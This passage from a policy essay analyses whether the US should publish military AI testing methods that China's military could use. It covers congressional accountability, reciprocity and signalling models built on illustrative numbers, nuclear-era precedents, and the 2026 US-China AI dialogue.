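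The *Times* helped keep this secret by holding its story for three years at the administration's request, according to NPR's *U.S. Helping Pakistan Guard Its Nuclear Arsenal* (2007). After the paper published the story in November 2007, the Columbia Journalism Review's *The Times's Three-Year Silence on Pakistan's Nukes* (2007) asked what the paper had known and why it hadn't told its readers. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn also reported the American interest in protecting the arsenal and the fear of a kill switch, the kind of publicity that a government accepting foreign help would rather avoid.

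The French programme stayed hidden for about 19 years and the Pakistani one for about six, so a government deciding whether to hide its purpose should consider how long it needs to. As an invented example, suppose that openly sending a test method to the PLA would do an administration ten units of political damage, and that exposure of a publication's hidden purpose would do 25, because it would add a charge of deceit. Hiding the purpose then does less expected damage only if the chance of exposure stays below 10/25, or 40 percent. That chance grows with time, and at 5 percent a year it passes 40 percent after ten years. The officials who approved the publication may have left by then, so they have less reason to worry than their government does.

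### The accountability objection

Congress has repeatedly tried to keep the Pentagon from helping the PLA. It has limited military contacts, and in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025 it banned Pentagon-funded research in collaboration with institutions on a list that includes many tied to China's military. An administration that used the published-information exclusions to improve Chinese weapons testing would come close to doing what Congress tried to prevent. If it also hid the purpose, members of Congress couldn't object, and voters couldn't hold anyone responsible.

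Defenders of publication can reply that Congress wrote the exclusion and chose not to restrict open research, so officials who publish are using a freedom it left them. This fits the sanctions law best, because Congress itself protected books and other informational materials there. It fits the export rules less well, because the State and Commerce Departments wrote the ITAR and EAR definitions of public information under powers that Congress had delegated. The State Department even tried to narrow its definition in 2015 without a vote in Congress. At most, Congress has known about these exclusions for decades and left them in place.

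That is still some evidence of what Congress accepts. Its recent restrictions concern collaboration, and members know that Chinese engineers can read American journals. But accepting that a rival may read research is different from approving a programme designed for the rival to read. The exclusions make the publication lawful whatever the motive, but they don't entitle officials to hide that motive from the people who pay for it. Kissinger's reasoning about France had the same gap. Even if the law didn't require him to ask Congress about negative guidance, he used that to avoid a question Congress might have answered differently.

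The same French programme also included a better precedent. Before American officials could discuss nuclear safety with France, they had to win over Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, particularly its chairman, Senator John Pastore. Nixon approved the talks in March 1971, but the guidance went out only in November, and the talks began in June 1972. The guidance allowed the Americans to explain the principles of coded locks but not the details, although one document suggests a loophole. The administration accepted the delay and kept the talks from the public, but the responsible members of Congress knew about them and could have objected.

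A government could do the same with assurance methods by telling a few senior members, in confidence, which methods it meant rivals to read and why. It could no longer deny the transfer to those members, but it could still deny it to others, at least for a while. The members might tell the press or refuse to go along. In October 2026 Moolenaar's committee released more than 700 pages of non-public records from research-security investigations, according to The Tribune's *US House Committee urges passage of SIRA Act*. Those records were unclassified, but an official considering a confidential briefing would take the release into account.

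Officials could instead state the purpose publicly in general terms, for instance that the Pentagon publishes test methods because accidents with any country's military AI could endanger Americans. They would then have little left to hide, and Congress could cut the funding if it disagreed. A hostile member of Congress would ask whether "any country" included China, and the programme would need an official willing to say yes.

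## Reciprocity and signalling: what a state gives up by publishing

Officials who tell Congress why they publish test methods can expect members to ask what China gives in return. Open publication does not oblige China to give anything, because anyone can download a handbook without agreeing to offer something in exchange. Publishing also does little to convince a rival of the publisher's good intentions, because governments publish for many reasons. How much the lack of reciprocity and the weak signal matter depends on the method and on what the publisher wants besides fewer accidents.

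### When only an exchange pays

Suppose the United States is deciding whether to let the PLA have a test method. Fewer Chinese accidents would be worth 1.0 to the United States, in arbitrary units. The method would also make Chinese weapons somewhat better, a harm of c to the United States. If China sent back a comparable method, learning it would be worth 0.8. Publishing alone therefore yields 1.0 − c, and an exchange yields 1.8 − c.

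| Cost in rival capability (c) | Publishing alone | Exchange | What pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.5 | +1.3 | Publishing, even with no return |
| 1.4 | −0.4 | +0.4 | Only an exchange |
| 2.2 | −1.2 | −0.4 | Neither |

Publishing without reciprocity leaves the United States better off when c is below 1.0. Between 1.0 and 1.8, only an exchange does, and above 1.8 the United States should keep the method to itself. Losing reciprocity therefore changes the decision only in the middle range.

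An exchange is always worth 0.8 more to a state than publishing, but when c is low, the state can't credibly threaten to withhold its method until it gets a trade. If c is 0.5, China can work out that the United States would rather share for nothing than not share at all, so China has no reason to offer anything in return. If China can't work this out, holding out means giving up a certain 0.5 for a chance at 1.3. That gamble is worthwhile only if the chance of a deal is above 0.5/1.3, or about 38 percent, and accidents can happen during the negotiations.

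Nobody has measured c for any assurance method, so placing methods in the three bands is guesswork. c must be close to zero for the sample-size formula, since the PLA's own reliability standard contains nearly the same mathematics. It is probably far above 1.8 for failure logs from a fielded weapon. The middle band might include a well-tuned recipe for run-time monitors, or the lessons a test center has drawn from its own mistakes. The value of 1.0 also varies, and might be several times larger for a method that prevents unauthorized launches. Publishing alone would then be worthwhile even at a c of 1.4.

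An exchange in the middle band is hard to arrange even if both governments want it, because they face a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose China faces the same figures as the United States, with c at 1.4. If both share, each gains 0.4. If only the United States shares, it loses 0.4 and China gains 0.8. Each government does better by keeping its own method, whatever the other does, so both keep them and gain nothing.

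The usual remedy is to replace one large swap with a series of small ones and stop as soon as the other side fails to deliver. A government that cheats gains 0.8 once, while one that keeps its word gains 0.4 in every round. If there is a 50 percent chance after each round that another will follow, honest exchange lasts two rounds on average and gains 0.8, the same as cheating. If the chance is higher, honest exchange gains more. The Cox report ended the laboratories' joint work with China within a few years of its start, so both sides have reason to doubt that American politics would allow a long series.

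A state that publishes may still get something back, but only Chinese publications prompted by American publishing count as a return. Americans can already read the PLA's public reliability standard and the papers in which Chinese defense experts complain about their testing. At a c of 1.4, publishing alone would have to raise the chance of a comparable Chinese release by 50 percentage points to break even, and a handbook seems unlikely to have that large an effect.

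### What a rival can infer from a publication

A signal is an act that tells an observer something about the actor's intentions because an actor with other intentions would be less likely to do it. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 0.4 chance that Washington is cooperative, meaning that it sincerely wants fewer accidents on both sides. Washington then publishes a test handbook. If 80 percent of cooperative states would do this, and 60 percent of uncooperative ones, Bayes' rule gives Beijing's new estimate:

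(0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.32 / 0.68 ≈ 0.47

Now suppose that Washington instead offers the method directly to the PLA. Only half of cooperative states would dare to do so, but only 10 percent of uncooperative ones would:

(0.4 × 0.5) / (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 0.20 / 0.26 ≈ 0.77

The percentages are invented, but they illustrate that a signal's strength depends on how much more likely a cooperative state is to send it than an uncooperative one. Here, cooperative states are 1.33 times as likely to publish and five times as likely to make the offer. Publishing looks the same whether a state does it mainly for its own testers, allies and industry or in the hope of helping the PLA. Officials can defend publication to Congress by citing those ordinary reasons, but the stronger that defence is, the less Beijing can infer from the publication about the state's intentions.

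Repeating a weak signal helps less than it seems to, because a government that published one handbook for its own testers will probably publish the next five for the same reason. Six handbooks would raise Beijing's estimate from 0.4 to 0.79 if each were independent evidence, but Beijing should treat them as closer to one piece of evidence than to six.

The direct offer has its own weakness, as the fear of a kill switch in American locks illustrates. An uncooperative state might offer a test method to plant a fault in the software, or to learn which weapons the PLA is having trouble with from its questions. If Beijing thought that 30 percent of uncooperative states would try this, the offer would raise its estimate only to 0.53.

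Scholars of international relations usually explain strong signals by their price. In a 2023 brief on AI, CSET defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will pay politically, financially or in reputation if it backs down. The brief describes four mechanisms, with examples from testing:

- A government ties its hands by making a public commitment, for instance to test its AI models, that it would be embarrassed to break.
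- It sinks costs by paying up front for something like a testbed.
- It takes on installment costs when it promises to keep paying, as with verification that continues for years.
- It accepts reducible costs when it pays now but may recover the money later, for example by investing in models whose workings people can interpret.

A handbook on its own is a weak signal, because it costs little to write and the government can stop following it without anyone noticing. The signal would be stronger if the Pentagon also publicly promised that its own weapons would meet the handbook's standards and paid for the facilities needed to do so. Journalists and members of Congress could then point out if it broke that promise.

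Even this stronger version of the promise would give Beijing good evidence that the United States is careful, but poor evidence of the friendliness Washington might want to show. A hostile state also has every reason to test its weapons well, because it wants them to work. Still, showing care may be more useful for preventing accidental war.

### Transparency about one's own testing

Transparency is a confidence-building measure when it lets a rival stop preparing for something that isn't happening. If a published account of American testing persuades the PLA that the Pentagon isn't rushing AI weapons into service, the PLA has less reason to shorten its own trials. This may make the PLA safer even if it learns nothing new about testing from the account.

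A general handbook with invented examples is the safest thing to give a rival's testers, but it doesn't show what American testers do. To show that, the Pentagon would have to publish its actual criteria, such as how much testing a safety-critical component needs, as the Track 2 paper of 2024 asked states to do. Publishing criteria reveals less than publishing test results, but outsiders can't easily check whether testers follow the criteria.

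A state could compromise by publishing only totals. A test office might report that it had examined 30 AI-enabled systems in a year and sent eight back for more work, without naming them. China couldn't check these figures, but congressional committees with access to the secret files could, and an office that lied to them would take a serious risk. A rival would still have to judge whether the eight were sent back because the testing was strict or because the systems were badly built.

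Rivals also watch how a government uses its money and staff. In May 2025 the Pentagon cut its operational test office, which reports to Congress each year on how new weapons perform in realistic trials, to fewer than 50 people, roughly half its earlier size. The Defense Department said this would save money and speed up fielding. A Chinese analyst who read a new American handbook on rigorous testing would probably have read about the cut too. CSET warns that a state that sends several signals at once may contradict itself, and here the analyst would likely give the cut more weight than the handbook.

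### Pointing the rival to the publication

A government can publish its safety methods and point them out to a rival without making an offer. When American diplomats drew Soviet attention to McNaughton's speech in 1962, they added no technical information, but they showed that Washington wanted Moscow to know about it. A state with no interest in Soviet safety would have had little reason to do this.

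If half of cooperative states and 20 percent of uncooperative ones would publish a handbook and point the rival to it, doing so would raise Beijing's estimate that the state is cooperative from 0.4 to 0.625. That is about halfway between the 0.47 from publishing alone and the 0.77 from a direct offer. The pointer also helps the right engineers find the handbook.

The United States gives up deniability once an envoy names the handbook to a Chinese official. It can no longer tell Beijing that it didn't care who read the handbook, and Beijing can tell anyone about the conversation. A congressional committee that learned of the conversation would have evidence of intent that the publication alone doesn't provide. The envoy's message is convincing partly because it gives Beijing something that could embarrass him.

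Officials can choose how much to give up for a stronger signal. A remark at a closed meeting would keep the matter from most of the public but commit Washington to less than a public statement would. A cabinet secretary's speech recommending the handbook to "every military, including China's" would send a stronger signal but leave no room for denial. As a middle option, the government could list the handbook among many documents at an official meeting, and Beijing would have to guess whether its inclusion meant anything.

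### Publishing at the same time

If two rivals published comparable methods together, each would get something in return without handing anything over directly. A well-known example is the United Nations conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, held in Geneva in August 1955, when the nuclear powers still kept much of their reactor physics secret. About 1,500 delegates came from 73 countries. The Americans built a working research reactor for the conference, and Soviet engineers described the small nuclear power station they had opened at Obninsk the year before.

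Competition for prestige led the superpowers to share research at the conference without needing a treaty or an agreement to swap particular papers. Every government had the same deadline and audience, and each superpower wanted to look more advanced and more generous than the other. A delegation that arrived with little to present would have embarrassed itself in front of the countries it hoped to impress.

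Several countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, had separately measured how readily uranium nuclei split when neutrons hit them. When their scientists compared the figures in Geneva, the results agreed closely. The comparison also gave each country good evidence that its own secret work was right, which it could not have obtained by publishing alone.

Two militaries could compare their AI testing methods without revealing anything about a weapon. Each could test the same public classifier on the same public driving images and publish the false-alarm rate it found, with its confidence limit. If one reported a limit of 1 in 1,000 and the other reported 1 in 100, at least one of them would probably be making a mistake, such as treating repeated frames as independent.

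The history of fusion research suggests that one state can start sharing its work without a deal. In April 1956 the Soviet physicist Igor Kurchatov, who had led the Soviet bomb programme, lectured at Harwell, the British nuclear laboratory, on Soviet attempts to control nuclear fusion. Britain and the United States still kept most of their own fusion research secret. They had declassified it by the second Geneva conference, in September 1958, where all three countries presented their work.

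Kurchatov's lecture was only one cause of the openness. Western scientists had been pressing for it, and fusion had turned out to be so difficult that the secrets were worth less than governments had hoped. In the terms of the payoff example, c had fallen, so publishing may have been worthwhile even if the other side shared nothing in return. Openness didn't produce immediate trust. Western physicists doubted the best Soviet fusion results until 1969, when a British team took its own laser to Moscow and measured the temperature inside the Soviet machine.

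The 1955 Geneva conference was also about civil energy, and both sides kept their weapon designs secret. But it made public much of the chemistry for separating plutonium from used reactor fuel, which a country can also use to make bombs. Governments would have less reason to compete over publishing candid accounts of weapons testing than over showing off reactors, because those accounts are mostly about what went wrong.

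Chinese and Western researchers have already published joint texts on AI safety. Since October 2023, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings, have brought together senior scientists including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. In Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed "red lines" for AI development, including that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. At later meetings in Venice and Shanghai, they asked governments and developers for safety assurances and ways to verify them.

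These statements solve the problem of who goes first, because everyone signs the same text and releases it on the same day. They give a tester little to use, since they concern advanced AI in general rather than weapons and set out principles rather than procedures. They also commit no government, so they are evidence about the scientists who signed them but only weak evidence about what Beijing or Washington intends.

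A less famous example comes closer to an exchange. Since October 2019, Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, have held 14 rounds of a Track 2 dialogue on AI and international security. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) write in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* that each side published reports from the project, including three on AI terminology. Publishing agreed definitions gives up almost no capability, which is probably why the partners could keep publishing through seven years of worsening relations.

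Governments could move from definitions to methods in stages. Each might publish a guide to sample sizes, then a blank form for reporting failures, then results from a shared public dataset, releasing each item only after the other side had matched the last. This would make publication, which is normally unconditional, partly conditional on reciprocity. But a government that withholds a document to press China also withholds it from its allies, and it must decide whether a vague Chinese document matches a detailed American one.

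### The 2026 dialogue and the incident channel

In 2026 the two governments began official talks that could in principle lead to such exchanges. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing that May to start a new intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Officials had previously met for talks in Geneva in May 2024, and that November President Biden and President Xi agreed that nuclear weapons should always stay under human control.

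China's commerce ministry said the two countries held the first session of their new AI dialogue during the eighth round of their economic and trade consultations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The White House had announced the dialogue, together with a channel for communicating about AI incidents, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington in September. Before the summit, Trump said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is," according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

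The two governments described the arrangement in nearly identical words, as ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows by setting them side by side. Both said the dialogue would cover the risks and benefits of the technology, which the American text calls "super intelligence," Trump's preferred name for AI. *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), a short notice from China's state news agency, Xinhua, describes the same two steps. None of these texts mentions weapons or testing.

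They also did not define an incident. Experts interviewed for *US, China plan AI incident channel*, by the US government's international broadcaster Voice of America, expected different things. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought an autonomous agent gaining unauthorized access to websites in either country was a likely reason to notify the other government. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during research from deliberate attacks, and said news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

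The threshold matters because it determines what a lack of reports means. If Washington reports every unauthorized intrusion and Beijing reports only physical harm, a month without reports from Beijing could include dozens of events that Washington would have reported. Triolo pointed out that each government would first need a domestic system that makes companies report serious incidents. Both could publish their definitions and blank reporting forms without disclosing any incidents, and each could then correctly interpret a lack of reports from the other.

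In a November speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release," according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He offered reciprocity in something close to assurance, but only for models that companies release, such as chatbots and coding agents.

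Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump announced afterwards that they would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but gave no details of their content or when officials would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report. They also met Vladimir Putin, and the three agreed only to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear risks. Russia has no part in the bilateral AI dialogue, so the dialogue offers no route for sharing methods with Moscow.

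### Whether the talks cover military testing

Bessent made public that the Shenzhen meeting had covered military AI. He told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI (Reuters, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks mentioned the agreement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither government had explained how the agreement would work.

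The Chinese account of the meeting is compatible with Bessent's but more general, and it commits Beijing to much less. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi calls for both sides to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, without mentioning weapons.

Bessent also spoke of humans being involved in "any military decisions", but then said that no "major military operation" should start without a human. A ship's defensive gun that fires automatically at an incoming drone would break the first rule but not the second. Most accidents that assurance is meant to prevent, such as a single shot from an autonomous vessel, are also smaller than a major operation.

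A human in the loop doesn't replace testing either. The analyst in the drone example approves every target, so the system would satisfy both of Bessent's versions. But only nine of the 109 proposals she receives each day are right, and the understanding doesn't require anyone to find this out before fielding the drone.

On the public evidence, military testing was not on the agenda at the end of November 2026. The talks began under economic officials, and the only testing Bessent mentioned was of models before release. Defense officials may have discussed more in private. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September summit's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow, though he told a panel that talking could help both governments understand the risks and so build confidence.

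How much a state gives up by publishing depends partly on whether an exchange of methods is likely. If a bilateral exchange of military test methods were likely, Washington would lose some bargaining power over methods in the middle band by publishing first. While no such exchange is in prospect, the main alternative to publishing a method is keeping it private, and middle-band methods should stay private because publishing them would do more harm than good. Civil model testing is different because Bessent has said he expects an exchange, and American officials might prefer to save an expensive new evaluation technique for it.

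Officials could also use the dialogue to refer to published work. An American official with a list of best practices for testing models could include a public statistics handbook that applies equally well to weapons. Naming the handbook would reveal nothing new, and the Chinese delegation could pass it on to anyone. Even so, the official would have to avoid discussing how the PLA might use it.

Other American actions weaken any signal this would send. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department issued its rule on remote access to advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Bessent said that the agreement on military AI had "nothing to do with competition". Beijing may not separate the two, since its officials have to decide whether a country that restricts China's computing power also wants China's weapons to be safe. The next chance to add substance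 to the agreement is a meeting between Trump and Xi at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### What Chinese scholars want from the talks

Chinese academics who follow these talks disagree about how much the talks should cover military matters. In the Tsinghua collection, Xiao Qian, the deputy director of the university's security center, proposes joint discussion of AI evaluation and safety testing, along with confidence-building measures for military AI. Like Horowitz and Scharre, she worries that governments will mistake malfunctions for deliberate attacks.

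Sun Chenghao, a fellow at the same center, is more cautious. On military questions, he wants the two countries to deepen the principles they already share, and he warns against "rushing into substantive military dialogues or technical cooperation". He thinks distrust and the difficulty of verification rule out much transparency about nuclear weapons for now. He would have Track 2 meetings work out the harder definitions, such as which strategic systems besides nuclear weapons should stay under human control. He sees far more room for cooperation in civilian fields.

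Xiao and colleagues write as scholars at a university with close ties to the Chinese government, and their two essays don't show what the PLA thinks. The essays are still useful evidence of what a Chinese official could comfortably defend. If Sun's caution is typical, even a sincere American offer of technical help with weapons testing would probably get a polite refusal. Publishing a method requires no reply, so Chinese engineers are free to use it while their diplomats decline to discuss it.

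Wu Xinbo of Fudan University was less worried about the choice of subject than about whether the two sides would follow through. He said after the Shenzhen meeting that working teams on both sides should now put the presidents' understandings into practice. For the understanding on human control, that would mean settling which decisions need a person, how much time that person must have, and what information the machine must show them. Each of these is partly a question for testers.

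Sun suggests starting by breaking nuclear weapon systems and conflict scenarios down into steps of deployment and decision-making, and identifying the risk at each step. He thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command is unrealistic, so the two sides would have to agree on where not to use it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war.

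Researchers in either country could write such scenarios with invented weapons and publish them. A scenario might follow a false missile warning from a classifier to the officer who has four minutes to judge it, and record what the officer can see at each point. A Chinese team could publish its own version. Readers in both capitals could then compare where each team had put the human decision and how much warning each had assumed the human would get.
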